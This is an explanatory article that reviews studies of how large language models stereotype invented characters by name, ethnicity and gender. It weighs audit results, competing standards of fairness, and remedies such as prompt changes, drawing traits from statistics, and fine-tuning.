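In every model, names were more strongly associated with the other fields than gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation were. Across the 12 models, the average strength of association was 1.195 between name and occupation, 1.155 between name and education, 1.143 between name and interest, and 0.96 between name and social class. Gender was strongly associated with occupation and interest, but much less with education and class.

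The researchers also measured how much the jobs of male and female characters differed by adding up the gaps between the percentages of men and women who worked in each occupational group. The total was 54 points for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, the most balanced models, and 90 for Mistral-medium, the least balanced. Half of each total is the share of male characters who would have to change group to match the female ones, which is 27% for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano and 45% for Mistral-medium.

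### How much the name scores can show

Cao and colleagues interpret the high name scores as evidence that names act as powerful social signals. Other explanations are possible because the models chose the names themselves, rather than responding to names the researchers had swapped. A model that keeps writing about the same Maria Garcia, a teacher, will get a high score even if it has no general tendency to make Hispanic women teachers. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but a second Maria Garcia with a different hobby would have stayed in.

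Chance could also raise the name scores. If only 1,000 of a model's 10,000 profiles had one of the 50 names that the researchers analyzed, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.22 in the table for name and education, close to the 0.25 threshold for a large effect. The adjusted score would then be about 0.9 with no real association. Chance raises the score more for a model that uses more varied names, because it has fewer profiles for each of the 50. GPT-5 may use more varied names than GPT-4o, since it used 1,128 different terms for ethnicity and GPT-4o used 57.

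The ethnicity scores are more reliable. The researchers merged the terms for ethnicity into six groups, so each group has many profiles and chance adds almost nothing to the scores. The scores rose sharply, from 0.68 for GPT-4o to 1.06 for GPT-5, so the newer model probably did link ethnicity more closely with jobs, education and interests.

These results are limited because each model was asked for a "diverse" cast of 20 in a single reply. If a model usually starts its list with an Asian software engineer and then a Hispanic teacher, that habit alone will link ethnicity with occupation. A user who requests one character at a time might not see the same link. The prompt also had no field for personality or religion, so the ranking doesn't show which model most often describes Japanese women as shy.

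### Who gets which job

In another large audit, *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent people in 41 US occupations. Each profile included a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. The researchers report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million.

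They compared the characters with figures for 2023 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This table shows how far each model was above or below the real share in a typical occupation, in percentage points:

| Group | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Mistral-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −23.7 | −44.3 | −17.7 | −34.6 |
| Black | −10.9 | −10.8 | −10.6 | −11.1 |
| Hispanic | +4.7 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +12.5 |
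| Asian | −2.8 | +12.6 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Women | +10.7 | −7.6 | +9.1 | +6.9 |

The most consistent result is a shortage of Black workers in the models' profiles. Black people make up about 12% of the US population, so a shortfall of 11 points leaves hardly any in a typical occupation. Exceptions in GPT-4's profiles included security guards and bus drivers.

The shortage of white workers is larger in the table, but part of it may come from a difference in categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts Hispanic people in a racial group, most often as white. A model that labels a character only "Hispanic" therefore lowers its white share, even if its share of Hispanic characters is correct. Nearly a fifth of US workers are Hispanic, so this could account for much of the gap. The difference in categories cannot explain why Gemini's shortfall is more than twice DeepSeek's, unless the two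 models label Hispanic characters differently.

The figures for women are doubtful because the paper's table shows three models above the real share, while one of its chart captions describes the same three as modestly below it.

Figures for a typical occupation also don't show the most extreme results. Averaged over all occupations and models, the Asian share of workers was 12 points too high, although in a typical occupation it was slightly too low in three of the models. A few jobs probably account for this difference. The Asian share of biologists was 87 points too high in Mistral-medium, and the Asian share of librarians was 82 points too high in DeepSeek. The Hispanic share of nurses was 90 points too high in Mistral-medium, and nearly every housekeeper was Hispanic in all four models.

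Gaps this large suggest that a model often settles on one kind of person for a job and repeats it. If so, the differences between models partly reflect which kind of person each one repeats for nurses or biologists. Generating 10,000 profiles per job measures that tendency very precisely, but only for one wording of the prompt. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase might change the results.

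In an informal test, Grok 4 behaved quite differently. It searched for population statistics and wrote a short program to draw each character's gender and race at random. This could correct the share of each group, but the names still came from narrow lists, such as Tyrone Davis and Jamal Washington for Black men and Wei Chen and Hiroshi Tanaka for Asian men. Counting ethnicities would make Grok look nearly free of bias, but someone reading the profiles might still see bias in them.

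### When the name belongs to the user

OpenAI's study of users' names compared six of the company's models: the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI explains that it expects and wants ChatGPT to adapt to a user's preferences. The study therefore looked for harmful stereotypes rather than for any difference.

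The researchers took the first message of real chats and had the models answer it again with different names stored for the user. They used 30 common names to compare women and men, and 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users. They sorted many of the messages into 66 tasks, such as debugging code, giving career advice and writing a story.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o messages, each with two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The researchers hid which answer went with which name because, when they included the names, GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference as harmful, and often did the same after they swapped the names.

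Answers vary from run to run, so some pairs will match a stereotype by luck. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

score = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One real message was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A user called Anthony got engineering projects 95% of the time, and a user called Ashley got them about half the time. If the rater counts every pair with education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony as harmful, the score is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45, or 45%. With "some" instead of "5", both users got engineering projects 95% of the time.

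In a random sample of English chats, the average score for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Scores were highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups.

They also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. On a selection of tasks, the gender scores were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before this stage as in the finished models. The reduction was largest for GPT-4o mini and smallest for GPT-4 Turbo. Later training alone can therefore make two versions of the same model differ greatly.

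The scores for gender are more reliable than those for ethnicity. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average ratings of a panel of people at 0.86 for gender. For comparisons with white users, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, but because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's so poorly for Hispanic names, they may have missed some stereotypes or included others that weren't there.

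### Why 0.1% and 95% can both be right

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the characters with male names engineers. This figure differs from the score below 0.1% mainly because the two measure different things, though they also come from different companies' models.

A user's name has nothing to do with the answer to a division problem, but a character's name is often the only information the model has about the person it must describe. The OpenAI average also covers many messages that almost any model would answer the same way for everyone. If one message in 450 showed as large a difference as the one about "ece" and the rest showed none, the average would be 0.1%.

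The score also doesn't measure any stereotype that appears equally often for all users. If a model made every nurse in its stories a gentle woman and every engineer a brilliant man, Ashley and Anthony would get the same stories and the score would be zero, although a profile test would show the stereotype. Similarly, if a character named Kazuyo always grows bonsai, whether the user who requested her is called Emily or Hiroshi, the score doesn't change.

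The rater counts only differences it rates as harmful and was told to ignore minor ones, while a test such as Siddique and colleagues' counts every difference that helps a classifier, including height and religion.

The two kinds of result are also consistent with each other. Rates were highest for stories, where the model invents the most, and GPT-4o mini's stories also changed slightly with the user's name. GPT-4o compared pairs of stories, one written for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's name. In 52.7% of pairs, it judged the woman's story more likely to use female pronouns for the main character, where 50% would mean no difference. It also judged that the women's stories contained more of the characters' emotions (52.1%) and that the men's had a slightly darker tone. These small differences are tentative, because GPT-4o's judgments of such features matched people's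 less well than its judgments of harmful gender stereotypes did.

### What OpenAI publishes about newer models

OpenAI has continued to test fairness to users, and its system card for GPT-5.5 lists a first-person fairness evaluation in the chapter on bias. A low score would reassure users with distinctive names, but it would be weak evidence about invented characters, for the reasons above.

The GPT-6 Astra card opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the launch. They include cyberattacks, attempts to trick the model, monitoring and risky situations, but none concerns how the model portrays people from different groups. The two large audits don't provide this information either. Their newest models date from 2025, and neither audit includes any version of Claude.

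### Do the tests agree on which model is better?

Some differences between assistants are too large to be chance, though a model's rank depends heavily on the test. Gemini was the only one of four models to overrepresent Asian workers in a typical occupation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the usual pattern in a test of reasoning.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model whose results vary between tests. It had the lowest (best) score of the 12 models in Cao and colleagues' Persona Brainstorm Audit, and it did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's test of users' names. In Siddique and colleagues' experiment, however, its profiles revealed the character's ethnicity and gender more often than those of GPT-3.5 or the two other models. These results can all be correct, partly because the most revealing fields in that experiment included religion and height, which were not part of the audit's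 prompt.

Both large audits tested GPT-4 and Mistral-medium, and their results for these two models mostly agree. GPT-4 scored lower than Mistral-medium in the Persona Brainstorm Audit (0.707 compared with 0.893). In the other audit, GPT-4's characters were closer to the US workforce for all four ethnic groups, though only slightly for Black workers, while Mistral-medium's were closer on the share of women. It is unclear whether the two audits used the same releases of each model.

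Changing only the prompt can change how models rank. Cao and colleagues repeated part of their audit with an added instruction to represent several kinds of diversity and avoid stereotypes. For gender and occupation, the models' ranking with this prompt had almost no correlation with their original ranking (−0.03). Sampling error is an unlikely cause, since the ranking for this pairing stayed the same when the researchers varied the number of profiles from 5,000 to 20,000. Someone choosing a model to write characters would therefore learn more from a small test with their own prompt than from a published ranking.

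### Do newer versions do better?

Newer models stereotype less on some measures. In OpenAI's study, every model that came after GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower rate of harmful stereotypes in stories than it did. GPT-5 included more men among its nurses than GPT-4o did. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a newer model's stories put foreign characters in the weaker role less often than an older model's did. The Persona Brainstorm Audit is the main evidence against this trend, and it covers more kinds of association than any of these measures.

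A new version may also replace one pattern with another. In the profiles by GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models, an average of 9.5% of gay characters worked in software and IT, about the same as the 10.2% of heterosexual characters. In the GPT-5 family, the figures were 22.3% for gay characters and 16.7% for heterosexual characters. GPT-5 mini gave 41% of its non-binary characters software and IT jobs, while many of the older models had put non-binary characters mainly in creative work. A developer who checked only for the creative-work stereotype would have recorded an improvement.

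A more capable model may write more coherent characters, which could explain GPT-5's high score. A profile may seem more convincing when the character's ethnicity, education, job and hobby all fit together, but each regular match counts as an association in Cramér's V. This would explain why progress in other respects doesn't automatically lower the score, though Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

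They recommend treating every upgrade as a "fairness risk" and checking the model before and after. For characters, this means giving the old and new versions the same names and prompts before the developer retires the old one, which is no longer possible for the Claude model that invented Kazuyo.

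## What a good description would be and what reduces stereotyping

Comparing two versions of a model shows how its characters have changed, but not whether they have improved. To judge improvement, a tester has to decide what makes a description good. Researchers have used at least four standards, and a description can meet one while failing another.

Suppose a user asks for a character called Laura Nguyen. Laura is a common Western first name and Nguyen is a Vietnamese surname, so the full name suggests a Vietnamese American woman. The model describes her as a quiet, hard-working Buddhist who votes Democratic and cooks phở with her grandmother.

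### Four standards for Laura Nguyen

The simplest standard is that a character's name should not affect the rest of the description. A tester replaces Nguyen with Miller and counts any difference against the model. This requires no statistics about Vietnamese Americans, and it suits traits such as quietness, which a surname gives no reason to assume. The main difficulty, as with Kazuyo and Emily, is that some differences are reasonable, because a user who chooses the name Nguyen probably wants it to affect the character.

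Another standard is that the characters should match population figures. According to Pew Research Center's *Facts about Vietnamese in the U.S.*, 37% of Vietnamese American adults are Buddhist, 36% are Christian and 23% have no religion, so 100 profiles of Laura Nguyen should include about 37 Buddhists. This standard catches exaggeration well, and it suits synthetic data that will stand in for a real population. But it can't be used to judge a single profile, and someone has to choose the population, since only 11% of all Asian American adults are Buddhist. Among Vietnamese Americans aged 25 and over, 59% of those born in the United States have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 29% of immigrants, and Laura's name doesn't show where she was born. She may also have taken the surname from her husband.

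A tester could instead compare the characters with the way people describe themselves. Vietnamese Americans know better than a statistician what matters in their lives, and their accounts show how much weight to give each detail. Laura can be a Buddhist without religion dominating her description. But people's answers depend on the question. Greenwood (2024), in *Vietnamese Americans*, reports that 64% most often call themselves "Vietnamese" or "Vietnamese American", but they were asked about identity. Someone who is asked about her day may never mention being Vietnamese. People also repeat stereotypes about themselves. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, collected 867 comments from a Reddit thread that asked users which stereotype was completely accurate about them.

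Finally, a tester can count only harmful differences, as OpenAI did in its study of users' names. This focuses on the reason for caring about stereotypes, and it doesn't count harmless details such as phở. But people disagree about what is harmful. For *StereoTales*, Giskard had people rate associations found in models' stories. As examples, it told them that a link between old age and retirement was generally benign, that one between basic education and conservative politics could reinforce a harmful stereotype, and that some might see one between being Muslim and being literate as positive. Harm can also build up across many descriptions. A rater who reads about one quiet Laura Nguyen will probably see no problem, even if the model makes every Laura Nguyen quiet.

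Here is how the standards apply to four of Laura's details:

| Detail | Name changes nothing | Population figures | Self-descriptions | Only harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | A fault if less common for Laura Miller | Fine in about 37 of 100 profiles | Fine if it doesn't dominate | Usually fine |
| Votes Democratic | Fine if every Laura does | Too common if nearly all do | Depends on whether people mention politics | Usually fine |
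| Quiet and hard-working | A fault if less common for Laura Miller | No suitable figures | A fault unless people say this of themselves | Probably a fault |
| Cooks phở with her grandmother | A fault if less common for Laura Miller | No suitable figures | Fine occasionally | Fine once, doubtful in every profile |

Equal treatment and accuracy conflict most clearly in politics. Several models in the profile tests made nearly everyone liberal, which treats Nguyen and Miller alike. But Greenwood reports that 51% of Vietnamese American registered voters are Republicans or lean Republican, compared with 42% for the Democrats, so treating the names alike in this way misrepresents the group.

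### Do models only reflect reality?

People often defend stereotyped characters by saying that models merely reflect the world, which is a good argument for some details. Pew found that 72% of Vietnamese Americans aged five and over speak Vietnamese at home, so a Laura Nguyen who speaks it with her parents is believable. The argument is much weaker for personality, because nobody has shown that women called Nguyen are unusually quiet.

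Even an accurate average is weak evidence about an individual. Buddhism is the most common religion among Vietnamese American adults, but 63% of them are not Buddhist. A model that always picked the most likely religion would make 100 out of 100 Vietnamese American characters Buddhist, even though Buddhism leads Christianity by only one percentage point. That is a greater exaggeration than in the earlier example, where 60% became 100%.

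The figures also reflect past events and inequalities. Immigrants made up 75% of the Vietnamese population in the United States in 2000 and 60% in 2023, so a model trained on older text may make too many characters immigrants. About 36% of Vietnamese Americans have a degree, compared with 56% of Asian Americans overall, partly because of who immigrated and what opportunities they had. A model that gives Laura less education for this reason applies that history to a character who could have had any background. This may be appropriate in a simulated census but not in a school exercise.

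*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to narrow the dispute by separating tests about facts, values and associations, because each kind needs its own interpretation and remedy. Whether Laura's family comes from Vietnam is close to a question of fact, and population figures help to answer it. Whether she should be the character who needs help is a question of values, which statistics can't settle. The phở is an association, and the concern is how often the model uses it.

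### When every character becomes the default

A model could also make the opposite mistake and avoid stereotypes by removing every cultural detail. If it wrote nothing about Laura Nguyen that it wouldn't write about Laura Miller, she would have the habits, food and holidays that the model writes by default, which are mostly those of the majority rather than neutral. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports a similar problem with talking animals. Models avoided giving most of them a gender, but made so many of the others male that female characters were nearly absent.

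Wang and colleagues argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to treat groups differently. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently is distinct from what other fairness tests measure. They also warn that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken this ability.

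*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. It suggests having the model first identify the differences that matter and then make a decision. On four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision in one step.

A user could try the same with Laura by asking the model, before it writes, to list what her name makes likely and which of those things matter to the story. But the benchmarks tested decisions about fairness, so the improvement may not carry over to fiction. Listing typical traits could even put stereotypes into the prompt that the model would otherwise have left out.

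### How people describe themselves

The most detailed evidence on self-descriptions comes from *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The researchers asked 141 people in the United States six questions each, including "Please describe yourself" and one about their average day. They removed answers that might have been copied or written by AI, which left 756 answers from 126 people.

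They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 play characters who matched the participants and answer the same questions. The four versions of the prompt ranged from specifying only race to giving a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 participants, three models and four prompts, there were 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

The researchers used the log-odds method from *Marked Personas* to find the words that set each group apart from white people. These are some of them:

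| Group | In the models' answers | In people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz, uplift | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, parents, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, traditions, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |

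Words about race and culture remained common even when the prompt gave a full profile. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a chatbot persona of a 50-year-old African American woman who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these topics, but the human participants generally didn't mention them all. They talked about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

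The models' answers were also more positive than the participants'. One program that scores tone from −1 to 1 gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", because the praise makes the stereotypes harder to notice.

They also measured variety, using the average distance between answers as Lutz and colleagues did. When the prompt gave only race, white personas scored 1.684, Black personas 1.388, Asian personas 1.110 and American Indian personas 1.101. The people in these groups all scored between 1.85 and 1.92. It is unsurprising that the personas were less varied than real people, since each group's personas came from the same short prompt. But that was equally true of the white personas, so it can't explain why the others were so much more alike. (The formula in the paper can't produce averages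 much above 1 for groups this large. The researchers doubled two of their other measures and probably doubled this one too, which wouldn't affect the comparison.)

Prompting with the full profile instead of race alone increased variety a little, from 1.621 to 1.713 for all personas together. People scored 1.910, so the fuller prompt closed about a third of the gap, though some of the increase is automatic because the full profiles differed from one another.

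The study has several weaknesses as a test of the self-description standard. Every prompt told the models which race to portray. The survey's introduction said that the study was about how people express their identities, but none of its six questions mentioned race, so the models had more reason to bring it up than the respondents did. The prompts also used labels rather than names. The survey asked for at least 500 words per question, or 3,000 in total, but took no more than 30 minutes, so many answers were probably shorter. Length could affect the scores.

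The participants' own words also show a problem with the standard. "Math" and "anime" set the Asian participants apart, and many readers would have called these words stereotypes if a model had produced them. There were only 26 Asian participants, so a few people could account for both words. But a model that copied such lists would still reproduce some stereotypes, even though the words came from the participants themselves.

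### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Siddique and colleagues included one in the prompt that produced Kazuyo, but a classifier could still often tell which group a character belonged to.

Adding an instruction on diversity and stereotypes to the Persona Brainstorm Audit did not significantly weaken any of the 16 associations across the six models Cao and colleagues tested. Asking the model to act as an expert in user research didn't help either.

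The instruction may even have made the associations slightly stronger. The researchers describe their test as checking for a reduction, which suggests that it was one-sided, and 14 of the 16 p-values were above 0.5. In a one-sided test, that means the average association became stronger in those 14 cases. But six models are too few to detect a small change in either direction, and the original prompt already asked for "diverse" profiles, so the instruction had less to add. The main risk of such an instruction is that a user may wrongly assume it has worked.

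### Giving the model a personality or a point of view

Some users try to get fairer text by giving the model itself a kinder personality. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. They measured the tone of texts about different groups, then calculated the average gap between groups:

gap = average of |tone for group i − tone for group j| over all pairs of groups

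Suppose the average tone is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three groups. The differences between pairs of groups are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the gap, which is their average, is 0.13. If a kinder personality raises every tone by 0.3, all the texts sound nicer but the gap is still 0.13. Similarly, in the results, personalities changed the overall tone but did not consistently narrow the gaps.

On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, giving a model a personality either did not change its bias or increased it. By default, GPT-4o mini scored 0 for gender and race but 70 out of 100 for physical appearance, so training seems to have reduced bias on the most closely watched topics but not on others. In one case, a personality low in honesty raised the appearance score to 100.

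Sommerauer and colleagues had six open models write short texts, both with no assigned identity and with each of 11 social identities, such as a socialist or a Baby Boomer. Each text was about a member of a group who had a stereotypical trait, its opposite or an unrelated trait. For example, a German might always be on time, not always be on time or hate mice.

The researchers measured how abstract the language was, because people tend to describe behaviour more abstractly when it fits a stereotype. "She is punctual", for example, generalizes more than "she arrived at nine". On a scale where 5 is the most concrete, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.00 for stereotypical traits when given no identity, 2.84 with a political identity and 3.00 with a generational one. The identities changed the wording, but the texts stayed generic. Models given a Millennial identity described Millennials no differently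 than models given the identity of another generation did.

The study by Sommerauer and colleagues is better evidence that an assigned identity doesn't add a real point of view than that every text contains a stereotype. They conclude that all the texts are stereotyped because all are abstract. This is debatable because, in the theory they use, bias appears as a difference in how expected and unexpected traits are described, and the models showed almost no difference.

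### Names and interviews in place of labels

Changing the form of the prompt has reduced stereotyping more than adding instructions has. Lutz and colleagues found fewer distinguishing words when prompts used names instead of labels, or presented a person's details as an interview. Both changes also made the number of these words more similar across groups. For self-descriptions by Gemma 3 27B, their statistical model implies a standard deviation between groups of 24.7 words when the prompt simply stated a label, 13.3 with a name, 14.7 with an interview and 3.3 with both. For Llama 3.1 8B, using both reduced it from 7.2 to 1.1.

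The interview format also stopped some models from switching languages. Gemma wrote 36.5% of its Hispanic characters' self-descriptions in a language other than English when given a direct label, and none when given an interview. But Llama 3.1 8B's share rose from 8.3% to 12.6%, so users should test the format on their own model.

Models can misread names, for example by having "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" live in Paris. Names also didn't make the characters more representative in the only comparison with real people that Lutz and colleagues could make, which was between the characters' answers to survey questions and those of the groups they represented. For OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models on this test, the average distance was 0.14 with direct labels, 0.12 with labels in an interview and 0.14 with names in any format. Random answers scored 0.25. Names may therefore reduce stereotypes partly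 by giving the model less information about the group.

Someone who asks for a description of Laura Nguyen has already given a name, so the practical advice is to add "a Vietnamese American woman" only if the story needs it. Asking for an interview may help further, but it is an awkward way to get a paragraph about a minor character.

### Choosing the facts before the model writes

A user can draw some of a character's facts at random from real statistics and put them in the prompt, so that the model doesn't choose them. If a program makes Laura Buddhist with a probability of 37%, the religions in a large set of profiles will match the population, whatever the model has learned. Grok 4 did something similar for gender and race when van der Linden and colleagues tested it, but the names it chose were still stereotyped.

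This works only if the program accounts for how facts are related when it draws them. About 60% of Vietnamese Americans are immigrants, and 56% speak English proficiently. If a program draws birthplace and English proficiency separately, about 18% of the characters will be born in the United States and not speak English proficiently (0.40 × 0.44). The real figure is about 4%, because 90% of Vietnamese Americans born in the United States are proficient. The overall shares of immigrants and proficient speakers would still look right, even though many of the characters would be implausible.

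The method also can't correct traits that it doesn't draw from a table. No table gives the right share of quiet women, so the model still chooses Laura's personality. Each fact in the prompt can also bring in its own stereotype, so a model given the word "Buddhist" may write a stereotypical Buddhist. For a novelist with one character, choosing the facts by hand works as well.

### Changing the model itself

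Developers can try to remove stereotypes in training. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI tested greatly reduced harmful differences in responses to users with different names. But Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* describes a study of older models in which training on human feedback made descriptions of Black people more favourable but hardly changed the hidden bias against people who wrote in African American English. If raters see only the description, they can't correct a bias that it doesn't openly express.

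Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, so that it answers as a particular population would. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) suggests that this may be more stable than prompting, which might change only surface features. But fine-tuning takes computing power and access to the model's internal numbers, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. Much of this work also uses opinion surveys, and a model that answers a survey as a Vietnamese American would might still give every character named Laura Nguyen the same hobbies.

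A more direct method is to change a model's internal numbers while it writes, for example by subtracting the pattern that a probe associates with shyness. It is hard to make this change precise enough that the name Kazuyo no longer makes a character shy but users can still request a shy character. It is unclear whether current methods can do this reliably for whole descriptions.

### Overcorrection

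Efforts to remove one stereotype can produce a different imbalance. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models' stories about 106 occupations and found that most models made between 65% and just over 80% of the characters female. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. According to Finkley and colleagues, Spillner had earlier found too many women in some stereotypically male jobs in ChatGPT's stories, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias.

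A model can describe more women without stereotyping less. Suppose it raises the share of women among mechanics from 5% to 40% and among nurses from 90% to 98%. It still portrays nursing as women's work, and now almost none of its nurses are men. Claude's Black neurosurgeons and the models that favored Black and Arab names in hiring are probably also cases of overcorrection. A developer who checks only whether a disadvantaged group does better would count all of these as successes.

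### What readers take from the characters

Few experiments have tested whether stereotyped characters change readers' beliefs, and the closest evidence is about what readers notice. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-written personas with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction who had little experience writing personas. Participants could tell them apart. They found the AI's personas clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more positive and stereotypical, which made them seem unrealistic and generic.

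So readers can notice stereotypes when they compare many characters, but the stereotypes may still influence them. The finding also doesn't show how a single profile affects a reader who has nothing to compare it with.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) studies people writing stories with predictive text, comparing stereotypical suggestions, suggestions that go against stereotypes and no suggestions. A similar experiment on readers could give one group stereotyped profiles, a second the same profiles with the names shuffled and a third no profiles, then ask all three groups about real people some weeks later.

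If the profiles shifted opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation, such an experiment would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual significance threshold. The argument about harm across hundreds of millions of users relies on effects that small, so a small study that found nothing would not refute it.
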